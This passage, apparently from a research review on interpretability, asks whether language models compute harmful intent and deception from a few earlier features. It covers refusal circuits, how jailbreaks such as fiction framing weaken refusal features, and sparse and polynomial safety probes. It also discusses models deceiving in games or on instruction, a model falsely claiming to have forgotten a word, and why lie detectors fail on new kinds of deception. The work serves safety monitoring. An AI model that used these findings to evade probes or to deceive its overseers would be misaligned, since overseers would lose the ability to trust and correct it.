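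A unit with few nonzero weights can depend on only a few inputs, so these results show that small rules are enough for some language modelling, but not that ordinary models use them. The factor of 16 may also overstate the difference for features, because Gao and colleagues counted individual units, and an ordinary model can spread a single feature over many units. They have begun training sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. If this works well enough, researchers could look for short rules in the sparse model and test them in the ordinary one.

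The number of features involved in a computation may grow with the size of the model. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for Qwen-3 models that extract facts from conversations, and collected the features that recurred across graphs. They then disabled the most frequent ones and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed, compared with disabling random features. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.70 for the top 10 features and 0.72 for the top 100, so the other 90 added little. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.22 to 0.36. The researchers conclude that larger models spread this computation over more features. They measured effects on the model's output rather than on later features, but if safety-relevant features also depend on more earlier features in larger models, they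 would be harder to trace there.

### Do later layers build on earlier results?

The number of indirect inputs to a feature can multiply with each layer if each layer builds on the results of the one before. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that many layers don't do this to any great extent.

Researchers skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B while it processed mathematical word problems, and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them substantially, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but still affected the predicted token. When the researchers skipped a layer only for earlier tokens, all but a few of the layers in the second half, those near the top, had almost no effect on what the model computed at later tokens. The second half therefore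 seems mainly to adjust the next-token prediction, with its layers working largely in parallel.

The models didn't use more layers for harder problems either. If a model solved a problem step by step across its layers, the numbers needed for later steps should matter in later layers. But in the arithmetic examples Csordás and colleagues examined, all the numbers in a problem mattered until about the middle of the model, whichever step they belonged to.

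This suggests that for features in the second half of the model, the number of inputs may grow more slowly than the worst case allows as we trace them back a few layers. It is less reassuring about features in the middle, where Templeton and colleagues found their features for deception and dangerous content, because the layers before that point do build on each other. The measurements also concern a layer's total contribution, which can stay nearly the same even if one of its hundreds of active features switches on or off.

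### Many short rules

An ordinary feature is most plausibly an OR of many small ANDs, with exceptions and a tail of weak inputs. Addition features have this form on a domain where researchers could check every case, and about a hundred two-input ANDs approximate most of the sampled attention features in GPT-2 small. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Friedman and colleagues searched only for pairs, and a transcoder can only return thresholded sums. The small counts are still some evidence, since neither method guaranteed that a hundred pairs would be enough or that a few dozen nodes would explain most of an output.

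An OR of 100 separate pairs depends on 200 inputs, so a feature of this shape isn't a small junta. It is closer to the sparse juntas and decision lists that replace juntas when inputs are rare, since its list of rules is long but only a few apply to any one text. As with the tribes function, it is much easier to explain why such a feature is on than why it is off.

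## Is harmful intent computed from a few earlier features?

If harmful intent resembles the ordinary features that researchers have traced, the model computes it from earlier features using a long list of short patterns with exceptions. Some researchers have studied this by changing features for particular harms and measuring the effect on features that make the model refuse. Others have trained probes to recognise harmful prompts from a model's activations and counted how many features the probes need.

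### Specific harms feed a general feature

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses harmful requests. It presents evidence that the model learns features for specific kinds of harmful request during pretraining. Finetuning then appears to build a general "harmful request" feature from them, which promotes refusal.

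The result doesn't show how many specific features there are, or whether one is enough to turn on the general feature. Lindsey and colleagues group related features by hand, so one box in their diagrams can stand for many features. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. They checked the graphs by changing features in the original model, but their method guarantees that some of these changes will agree with the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

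Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the link between harm and refusal in two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven kinds of harmful request, they selected the 20 SAE features that seemed to matter most for refusing. Seven features were selected for every kind of harm in Gemma, and ten in Llama. The researchers called these shared features refusal features and the others harm features, since the others seemed to represent particular harms such as violence or drugs.

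Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a hundred times as many random features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. This suggests a dozen or so features can have a large influence on refusal, but the numbers probably overstate it. The researchers pushed the harm features below zero, which is a bigger change than switching them off. They had also picked all their candidates from features whose directions resemble the refusal direction. Weakening such a feature partly weakens the refusal signal itself, and the random features lacked this resemblance. A fairer comparison would have used random features whose directions were equally close to the refusal direction.

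Yeo and colleagues compared jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, with plainly worded versions of the same requests. When the jailbreak worked, the refusal features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama. The harm features were 49% weaker in Gemma but only 10% weaker in Llama. Since Llama's harm features stayed mostly active, something other than their absence must have weakened its refusal features.

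In one example from Gemma, the refusal features fell sharply at a word that presented the request as fiction. After that word, suppressing the harm features made much less difference. The invented harmful-request rule behaves the same way, because once "fiction" has turned the feature off, removing "dangerous substance" changes nothing. However, features that are already weak can't fall much further, which could also explain the result.

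### AND or OR?

If harmful intent is an OR over features for many harms, any one of those features should be enough to activate it. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) reports a similar result for refusal, using three borderline prompts that Gemma-2-2B normally answers. For each prompt, the researchers found individual upstream features that made the model refuse when turned up. On a prompt about a laboratory experiment, for example, turning up a feature for infectious disease was enough.

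But the chosen prompts were already close to being refused. If refusal depends on a weighted sum of hundreds of features, a small increase from one feature would also trigger refusal when the sum is just below the threshold. An OR, by contrast, would respond to a single harm feature even on a prompt about gardening.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, did start from harmless prompts, in the larger Gemma-2-9B. Arditi and colleagues had reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. Khindkar and Povarova looked for separate directions for refusing harmful requests and refusing questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" The two directions they found are about 75 degrees apart. The harmful-request direction has a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the single refusal direction, compared with 0.24 for the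 other.

At layer 20, they then disabled the 250 features that differed most between harmful and neutral prompts. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 55%, but the model still refused every question about itself. Disabling the 250 features for questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. They also tried the reverse, setting the 250 harm features to their usual level for harmful prompts while the model read 50 harmless questions. The model refused eight of them, and it refused none when random features were set instead.

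These results support an OR over at least two broad reasons for refusing, since removing one reason leaves the other almost intact, but they don't support a short rule within the harm category. The dictionary has about 16,000 features, of which roughly 91 are active on a typical token, so 250 is a generous limit for a short rule. But those 250 were neither necessary for most refusals nor sufficient for more than a few. Either the signal is spread over more features, or the ranking missed some important ones. The second is quite possible, because the researchers ranked the features using only ten prompts per category and tested the effect of disabling them on 10 to 20.

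Refusal also seems to carry more information than a single on/off value. When Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests to questions about the model, the model usually still refused, but words such as "harmful" and "illegal" became about four times as frequent. Lee and colleagues found that the wording of a refusal matched the feature that had triggered it. An OR discards which input was on, so later layers must use something besides its output. Khindkar and Povarova also cite work by Joad and colleagues, who extracted directions for eleven categories of refusal. Adding any one of these directions caused refusals about equally well, and they differed mainly in how the model refused.

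The circuits look more like an OR over many harms, with exceptions such as fiction, than like one AND of a few features. The part of the circuit for each harm may still contain ANDs, such as one that combines a substance with a request for instructions. To find out, researchers would have to set two upstream features to all four combinations of on and off, and none of these studies did this.

### How many features does a probe need?

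A sparse probe adds up the weighted strengths of at most $k$ features and compares the total with a threshold. If a probe with three features could detect harmful prompts as well as one that uses every activation in a layer, harmful intent would be close to a simple rule over three features in that layer.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a test in 2025. They expected the sparse probes to do well because they assumed that harmful intent is a short logical formula over basic concepts, such as danger, violence and signs of a jailbreak, and that an SAE would have one feature or a small group of features for each concept.

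They trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts. Some were harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. Others contained a harmful request inside a harmless task, such as counting the words in the request. To test how well the probes transferred, they used a second set of prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as listing synonyms for the key words.

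The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An ordinary linear probe, which reads all the activations, scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and about 0.999 on new kinds. Probes with a single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes with five or more features closed most of the gap. With about 20 features, they fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kinds, but were clearly worse than the linear probe on new kinds of prompts.

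The linear probe's success shows that harmful intent is more than an OR over harmful topics. A request to count the words in a harmful text would turn on features for the topic, so an OR of those features would wrongly flag it. By layer 20, the activations evidently differ between requests that mention something harmful and requests for help with it.

The sparse probes' results are consistent with a rule that has many inputs. As with the OR of 200 rare features, a short list of features misses most cases, so twenty features might cover the harms and jailbreaks in the training data but miss others. However, the requests, jailbreaks and harmless tasks all changed together in the transfer set, so we can't tell from the overall score which change caused the problem.

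### Earlier results with trees and other concepts

Sparse features looked more promising in preliminary experiments at Anthropic, which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). They trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. On prompts translated into other languages or encodings, a classifier using SAE features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one using raw activations. The SAE classifier could draw on many features, so its success is little evidence that a few would be enough.

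Their decision trees bear more directly on the report's question. A tree of depth two used three features, which were active on text about dangerous pathogens, aerosols and keeping pathogens viable. The thresholds were all close to zero, so the tree only checked whether each feature was on. That makes it a small Boolean function that is easy to read. But even the best tree, which had depth five and could use up to 31 features, did worse than a weighted sum of features. So a short rule captured part of this one narrow kind of harm, but less than a longer list of weighted features did.

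*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with standard methods on 113 classification tasks, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. SAE probes with 128 features generally did better than those with 16. An SAE probe was the best method on validation data for only 14 tasks. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary linear probes.

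The number of features a probe needed varied with the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues started with eight features for each of three tasks and removed those that looked least relevant. For detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, one feature transferred better than eight, because some of the others correlated with the answer only by chance. They concluded that all eight were necessary for deciding whether a historical figure was a politician. Detecting harmful intent is probably more like the politician task, since harmful intent covers many different cases.

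### Adding products to a linear probe

A linear probe can't represent interactions such as parity. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, therefore added products of activations:

$$P(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} z_i z_j + \dots$$

Here $z_i$ is the $i$-th activation at one layer, averaged over all the tokens in the prompt. The first two terms form an ordinary linear probe, the next adds products of pairs of activations, and the researchers continued up to products of five. They trained the terms in order, keeping the earlier ones fixed, so that a monitor can stop after any term. They call the result a *truncated polynomial classifier*. The monitor uses the sign of $P$ to decide whether to flag a prompt. If the higher terms improve the classifier a lot, that suggests the rule has a threshold degree above 1 in that layer's activations.

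The pair term alone would need about 29 million weights for the 5,376 activations in Gemma-3-27B. Oldfield and colleagues replaced each term of degree $k$ with a sum of 64 powers,

$$\sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_r (u_r \cdot z)^k,$$

where each $u_r$ is a direction that the classifier learns. This reduces the pair term to about 344,000 weights.

On WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many jailbreaks, the extra terms helped only slightly. Using all the terms raised the F1 score on the test set by between 0.04 and 1.35 points over a linear probe across four models. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. Most prompts didn't need the extra terms. A monitor that added terms only when its prediction was uncertain often matched the full classifier, with little more computation than a linear probe.

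The gains are larger than average for some kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of test prompts that the classifier labelled correctly at layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B for each maximum degree.

| Kind of prompt | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information about individuals | 69.1 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| Stereotypes and discrimination | 67.1 | 68.4 | 71.1 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
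| Help with fraud | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 85.0 |
| Cyberattacks | 95.8 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Violence | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Copyright violations | 80.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| Harmless prompts | 93.4 | 93.5 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 93.5 |

For private information, pairs provide most of the gain. This makes sense, since an address is harmless in most requests and becomes a problem when combined with a particular person and purpose. For stereotypes, each increase in degree helps. But judging from the percentages, each category has only about 80 test prompts, so going from degree 1 to degree 5 gains eight prompts for private information and seven for stereotypes.

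A gain at degree 2 could also arise without two features interacting, because the square of a single direction's strength is a degree-2 term. This term lets the classifier respond in a curved way to one feature. Oldfield and colleagues found that classifiers with one direction per degree didn't reliably beat linear probes, so a curved response to one direction probably doesn't explain the gain, but curved responses to several directions could.

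Each product that the classifier learned also contributed very little. For a prompt asking how to build a nuclear bomb, the terms up to degree 2 summed to 18.11, and the most important pairs of distinct activations contributed 0.005 each. An individual activation is usually not a meaningful feature, so this doesn't rule out a short formula in terms of features. Oldfield and colleagues suggest building polynomials from SAE features as a next step, which would test the question more directly.

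### Why did the sparse probes fail?

The sparse probes in the DeepMind experiment could have failed because harmful intent depends on many features. But they could also have failed because the dictionary was poor or the labels didn't match the model's concept of harmful intent.

The SAE's dictionary accounts for at least part of the gap between sparse and linear probes. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Compared with a probe on the original activations, these lost about 0.002 in AUROC on familiar kinds of prompts but 0.04 to 0.05 on the transfer set. A limit on the number of features can't explain that loss, because these probes could use every feature at once. Training the SAE further on chat data also closed about half of the gap. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, a classifier given only what the SAE had failed to reconstruct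 did about as well as one given the features.

Even a better dictionary might not be enough. Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in response to the DeepMind results that sparse probes might not transfer much better than ordinary ones even if an SAE captured everything perfectly. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers transfer better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs work. One reason sparse probes might not transfer better is that training can select the wrong features. Smith and colleagues noticed early on that one of their best features detected question marks, which helped only because the harmless prompts included questions and the harmful ones didn't. They corrected this, but less obvious patterns of the same kind may have remained.

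The labels are a separate problem, because people's definitions of harm vary. Oldfield and colleagues applied a linear probe trained on WildGuardMix to ToxicChat, a dataset with different labelling rules. It caught 79% of the prompts labelled toxic, but only 33% of the prompts it flagged had that label. The full polynomial raised these figures to 82% and 44%. It still flagged prompts that are not labelled toxic in ToxicChat, such as a request for a love story in which the girl dies. A model's own feature for harmful intent could differ from both sets of labels, and a probe would then need extra features to reproduce either set.

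In the discussion with Marks, another commenter suggested avoiding this problem by predicting the model's behaviour instead of the labels. Yeo and colleagues ran a test of this kind, training probes on plainly worded prompts and evaluating them on jailbreaks that had worked. They counted a probe as correct if it classified a jailbreak as harmless, since the model had complied. Probes that used only the refusal features were right 85% of the time in Gemma and 66% in Llama, while probes on all the activations were right 52% and 3% of the time. A few features can therefore predict refusal fairly well. However, the Llama probe on all the activations would have been the better monitor, because it flagged 97% of the successful jailbreaks as harmful, compared with 34% for the probe on refusal features.

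Labels are a less likely explanation for the DeepMind result, because the ordinary linear probe predicted them almost perfectly even on new datasets. Smith and colleagues suspect several causes. The loss from rebuilding the activations shows that the dictionary is one of them. The need for many features is a plausible second cause. It fits the evidence from circuits, but no probe experiment has isolated it.

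### What probes can't show about earlier layers

All these probes read features from a single layer, so they provide only indirect evidence about how the model computes harmful intent. Because the residual stream carries features forward, a one-feature probe could succeed at layer 20 even if the model had computed that feature from hundreds of others in earlier layers. A sparse probe could also fail even if the model computes harmful intent from only three earlier features, because the dictionary at layer 20 might split the result into dozens of features.

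In Llama-3.2-1B, Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe had a test F1 score of 80.0 at layer 2 and 82.9 at layer 8, its best layer. The model has done little computation by layer 2, so a weighted sum of signals close to the words themselves predicts the labels almost as well as the best probe does. This rough comparison suggests that much of what people label as harmful follows from many small cues in the wording. The model's own harmful-request feature may work differently, because a probe can use cues that the model doesn't use.

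## Is deception computed from a few earlier features?

Deception is harder to trace than harmful intent because it often leaves no sign in the text. For example, whether "I do not know the answer" is a lie depends on whether the model could have answered correctly. Researchers have found small sets of features and attention heads that strongly affect whether a model deceives, but they haven't established how these parts combine. Detectors trained on one kind of lie tend to fail on others, which may mean a model has several rules for deception instead of one.

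### The inputs a lie needs

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement the model asserts but believes to be false, and defines the model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. For a true-or-false question, this makes lying a parity (XOR) of two inputs. The answer is a lie if the model represents the statement as true and says it is false, or the reverse. Applying a threshold to a weighted sum of those two inputs can't compute this. A false "I do not know" needs only an AND, because it is a lie when the model denies knowing the answer and does know it. The model's purpose probably matters as well, because an actor who recites a false line isn't lying.

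A deception feature could therefore be a function of just three inputs. But those inputs would be abstract, and one such as "knows the answer" could itself depend on many earlier features.

A feature that responds to text about lying may have nothing to do with this rule. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) checked published SAE features for Google's Gemma models on transcripts in which a model lied during a game. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the transcripts, and only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. The labels were generated automatically, so some may be wrong. When Templeton and colleagues forced a secrecy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its highest observed strength, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

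### Ten features for keeping a secret

The most detailed circuit so far comes from *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, which used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. In each of 100 prompts, the researchers gave the model a meaningless string of characters, told it to keep the string hidden, and then asked for it. They counted any reply that withheld the string as deceptive, so a model that openly refused to reveal it would count as deceptive even though it had said nothing false.

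The researchers started from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" in attribution graphs, followed the links, and noted features that seemed to concern negation, concealment or secrecy. They kept a feature if changing its strength reversed the model's behaviour on a prompt. This gave 112 features, including a few duplicates. They then studied the ten that appeared in the most prompts.

The table counts a link between two of these ten features if it appeared in at least 30% of the prompts. A feature can only feed features in later layers, so the last column gives the largest number it could have fed.

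| Feature | Layer | Prompts where it appears | Features it feeds | Features in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscuring information | 23 | 95 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation and inability | 23 | 91 | 0 | 6 |
| Secrets/confidentiality | 8 | 86 | 6 | 8 |
| Hide/hidden | 26 | 78 | 0 | 2 |
| Hiding or concealing | 7 | 63 | 3 | 9 |
| Data privacy | 29 | 63 | 1 | 1 |
| Masking or delays | 26 | 60 | 0 | 2 |
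| Data privacy/secrets | 31 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Darkness and secrecy | 26 | 56 | 0 | 2 |
| Negation | 24 | 55 | 0 | 5 |

"Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" supply 12 of the 16 links. This is partly because of their layers, since features in the last few layers have almost no later features to feed. But layer doesn't explain all of it, because "negation and inability" is in the same layer as "obscuring information" and feeds none of the six features that "obscuring information" feeds. The table leaves out inputs from outside these ten features, so it doesn't show how many inputs any of them has in total.

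The researchers tested the features by either adding five times a feature's current strength or subtracting it. Lowering all ten features made the model reveal the string on every prompt where it had withheld it. Raising them made the model withhold the string on 21% of the prompts where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the string on half of the prompts where it had withheld it. So either strengthening these features doesn't always increase secrecy, or raising them to six times their original strength disrupts the model in other ways.

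The researchers then changed only the two prominent features and compared the effect with that of changing each of the 28 pairs from the other eight, which served as controls. Lowering the prominent pair ended the secrecy every time, while lowering a control pair ended it 45.8% of the time on average. Raising the prominent pair produced secrecy in 17.3% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the control pairs. The paper gives p-values below 0.001, although a pair would rank first among 29 by chance about 3% of the time.

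### Does the pair form an AND?

The result of lowering both features fits an AND, an OR and a plain sum equally well. Lowering both would end secrecy if it needs both features, if either one is enough, or if each adds a large amount to a total that has to pass a threshold. Changing only one feature would have different effects under these rules, but the paper reports no results for either feature alone.

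The method also scales features rather than switching them on and off. A feature of strength 2 goes up to 12 or down to −8, well below the 0 that would mean off. A feature of strength 0 stays at 0, so raising the pair can't show what happens when an absent feature appears.

Selection probably explains some of the gap between the pair and the controls. The two prominent features appeared in 95 and 86 of the prompts, while some of the control features appeared in fewer than 60. Pairs that are active more often have more chances to change the outcome, because multiplying an inactive feature does nothing. The researchers had also kept only features that could reverse the model's behaviour.

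A simpler explanation could also account for the whole circuit. Every prompt told the model to hide something, so lowering features for hiding and secrecy may have interfered with its processing of that instruction. The result would then show how the model processes a request for secrecy, but not how it computes whether to deceive.

Templeton and colleagues did change single features, though on only one prompt. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer can't do, and it claimed that it had. The model revealed the word when they set a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum, and also when they activated a feature for openness and honesty. Since either feature was enough, the false claim seems to have required both to be weak. But a weighted sum of the features would behave the same way if each change were large enough.

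The number of features in a study often reflects how the researchers searched. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picked the two SAE features in each layer that differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions. These features were nearly binary, strongly active under one instruction and barely active under the other. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) built a lie detector from 1,598 features whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" and "deceit". Neither number measures how many features the model uses.

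### When a model commits to deceiving

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, into five situations where deception gives an advantage. They did not instruct the models to deceive. In the card game Bluff, players lay cards face down and can misstate their rank. The other situations involve a maze guide paid per instruction, an investment adviser on commission, a used-car seller, and a job candidate who can invent a better offer. The rules of each situation determine whether an action counts as deceptive, so nobody has to judge the text.

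To find when a model commits to deceiving, the researchers cut its reasoning off after a given sentence, let it continue 50 times, and counted how often it deceived. They called a sentence a commitment point if it raised this rate by more than 30 percentage points. In one Bluff example, the model weighed its options and then wrote a sentence that began "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is". Depending on the model, between 16% and 58% of deceptive reasoning traces contained a commitment point, typically around 60% of the way through. The remaining traces had no jump that large, so models don't always commit to deception at a single sentence.

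They then looked for attention heads that support the commitment. Each test compared two continuations from just before a commitment point, the original deceptive sentence and an honest alternative. They ran the model on the deceptive sentence while replacing some heads' outputs with those from the honest one, and measured how much less likely the deceptive words became. Using only Bluff, they ranked the heads and kept doubling the number replaced until the average probability per token fell by at least half.

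This took 8 attention heads in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 32 and 64 in two Qwen models, and 128 in GPT-OSS-20B, or between 0.8% and 8.3% of each model's heads. Replacing these heads' outputs lowered the probability by 46 to 75% on new Bluff examples. In the other four situations, it lowered the probability by 31 to 77%, whereas replacing the outputs of random sets of heads usually lowered it by less than 15%.

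The transfer suggests that different forms of deception share some mechanisms. However, an honest sentence from the same point also differs in content, such as a different card or product, and the chosen heads may carry that content. The researchers also tried outputs from unrelated deceptive sentences, which had less effect, but those sentences come from other contexts and so differ in content too. A deceptive sentence from the same point would have been a better comparison.

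The effect on behaviour was smaller. In one of the Qwen models, pushing the 32 heads towards honesty for the first 50 tokens after the cut reduced deception from 63% to 52% on average. The researchers expected a modest effect, because the model could still commit to deceiving later. The labels are also imperfect, since the maze guide counts as deceptive whenever it recommends anything but a shortest path, even by mistake.

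### How few heads carry lying?

In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues found a similarly small set of attention heads for lies on instruction. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. They then chose heads to disable one at a time, each time picking the one of the model's 1,024 heads that reduced lying most when disabled along with those already chosen. With 12 heads disabled, the model gave wrong answers about as often as when it tried to answer correctly.

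They also traced where the model computes the lie. Chat models place a few formatting tokens between the user's question and the reply. The model moves information about the subject of the question ("Australia") into these tokens around layer 10, and information about the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. Around layer 13, it moves the result to the last token before the reply. Blocking attention to either the subject or the instruction made the lies worse.

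This looks like an AND of subject and instruction, but a model that can't see the subject may still be trying to lie and doing it badly. The score doesn't rule this out, because it runs from 0 for the truth to 9 for a convincing lie, with nonsense scoring 3. The researchers also compared lying with telling the truth, so we don't know whether the same heads would matter for other unusual instructions, such as answering in rhyme.

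The experiments suggest that the information passes through few heads, which is compatible with either a short rule or a long one. Each head writes a list of numbers that can change many features at once, so 12 heads could carry the combined effect of thousands of earlier features.

### Why detectors fail on new kinds of lie

If every lie activated the same feature, a probe trained on one kind of lie should detect the others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on four large models told to lie about true-or-false statements. With the most data and full access to the models' activations, the average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of this kind of lie and 0.67 on other kinds. When a model chose a wrong answer because the context suggested harmful use, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data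 generally made transfer slightly worse. The Llama probe transferred best to a game whose prompts can also tell the model to lie.

The probes may therefore have learned to detect the instruction. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors likewise scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on deception that followed an instruction but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception (0.5 is chance). In *Rift* (2026), a probe transferred perfectly between lies about geography, science and history, but every lie came from the same role-play template and every honest answer from a short, direct question, so the probe may have detected the prompt format instead of deception.

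Poor transfer could mean that deception is an OR of several small rules, one for each kind of lie, so a probe trained on one kind would learn only the rule for that kind. Al Zami and colleagues found some support for this by measuring two ingredients separately. For the first, they had models play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between the average activations. For the second, they compared questions a model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial of knowledge.

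They tested both directions on cases where Llama-3.3-70B had said exactly "I do not know the answer", 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly. The character direction had an AUROC of 0.72, within the range of random directions, and the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.79, just above that range. The knowledge direction also worked on Mistral, barely on Qwen, and not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. Across all kinds of lie, though, the character direction did better than the knowledge direction on Llama, and adding the knowledge direction to it gave no clear improvement on average. Different kinds of lie thus seem to depend on different features. However, the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the knowledge direction may partly have detected their topics.

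Another explanation is that different kinds of lie share a signal, but probes learn something else. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) restricted probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a few of the main directions of variation in the training activations. With the right directions, the probes did nearly as well on new kinds of deception as probes trained on those kinds. The directions that ordinary probes weighted most heavily seemed to encode superficial features of the training text. When another language model chose the directions from their descriptions, the probes closed 78% of the gap on insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

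*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes cases where a truth probe fails in a new setting, although a newly trained probe can still recover the information there. Switching to SAE features doesn't solve this problem by itself. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), they detected deception about as well as raw activations or slightly worse, except for some lies under pressure from harmful requests.

The two explanations are compatible. Several kinds of lie could start from different inputs and still pass through shared heads or directions later, as Merrill and Srivastava's results suggest. Probe scores can't settle this, because a probe can fail even when there is a single shared rule and succeed when there is a mixture of many.

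### The missing truth table

No study has yet measured the truth table of a deception feature over its upstream features, or the Fourier spectrum that follows from it. It would help even to record how often the model withholds the string under each of the four on/off combinations of the two prominent secrecy features. The interaction formula from the masking experiments would then distinguish an AND, an OR and a plain sum.

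A fuller version is feasible for a small model. "Obscuring information" is in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, and most of the 112 listed features are in earlier layers. Setting ten of those earlier features on or off in every combination takes 1,024 runs per prompt, or about 100,000 runs for 100 prompts. The resulting coefficients would show how much of the variation comes from single features, pairs and larger groups. Repeating the experiment with a different ten would give some idea of how many inputs the first set missed.

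That would still explain only a feature for hiding information on request. To study a model's own lies, researchers would first need a feature that turns on when the model lies and stays off when it merely discusses lying. *The Secret Agenda* suggests they can't find such a feature by its label.

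## Does the answer depend on how features are chosen?

The answer depends on how features are chosen because a function's junta size and degree depend on which inputs it is written in terms of. A later feature can have one input in one dictionary and hundreds in another, even though the model's arithmetic is the same.

### One function, two dictionaries

Suppose a later feature is on when exactly one of *a* and *b* is on, which makes it their XOR. On the ±1 scale it equals $-ab$, so it has two inputs and degree 2. If we add an entry for "*a* differs from *b*" to the dictionary, the later feature becomes a copy of that entry, with one input and degree 1.

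Lying in answer to a true-or-false question is an XOR of this kind, because the model lies when its answer differs from its belief. If a dictionary had a feature for "the answer contradicts the model's belief", lying would depend on that feature alone, but this wouldn't explain how the model compares its answer with its belief.

Changing coordinates can change the number of inputs a function has without changing its degree. Suppose we replace $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $w = x_1 - x_2$. Then $x_1 = (u+w)/2$ has two inputs instead of one, while the product $x_1x_2 = (u^2-w^2)/4$ still has degree 2. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that degree stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift. In one test, they fitted a quadratic that used only 50 terms, changed the coordinates, and allowed only the same 50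 terms. The fit became far worse than always guessing the average. A full quadratic, rewritten for the new coordinates, gave the same scores to ten decimal places.

However, each dictionary feature has a threshold as well as a direction, so using a dictionary does more than change coordinates. Suppose an SAE feature's direction is the sum of the directions for two concepts. If its threshold is high enough, the feature is on only when both concepts are present. The SAE has then computed an AND that the model may never have computed, and a later feature that needs both concepts would then appear to have one input instead of two.

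### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often split one concept into many features, and whether a rule looks simple can depend on which concepts split. If "dangerous substance" splits into 200 features, one per substance, the harmful-request rule again has 202 inputs. But if the harmful-request feature also splits by substance, each of the 200 resulting features depends only on a request for instructions, its own substance and the absence of fiction.

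Similar features can also be hard to tell apart, as Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt found with Llama 3.1 in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). Researchers who merge near-duplicates differently would then count different numbers of inputs.

*Absorption* makes features appear to have exceptions that aren't in the model. On a text about algebra, features for "mathematics" and "algebra" should both be on. Training rewards an SAE for using fewer features, so it may build the mathematics direction into "algebra" and leave "mathematics" off. The rule for "mathematics" then seems to include AND NOT "algebra". In the same way, a general harmful-request feature could stay off for a request about nerve agents because a more specific feature is on. This would look just like the real exceptions that Friedman and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. A linear probe for the general concept could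 help distinguish absorption from a real exception, because under absorption the concept is still present in the activations.

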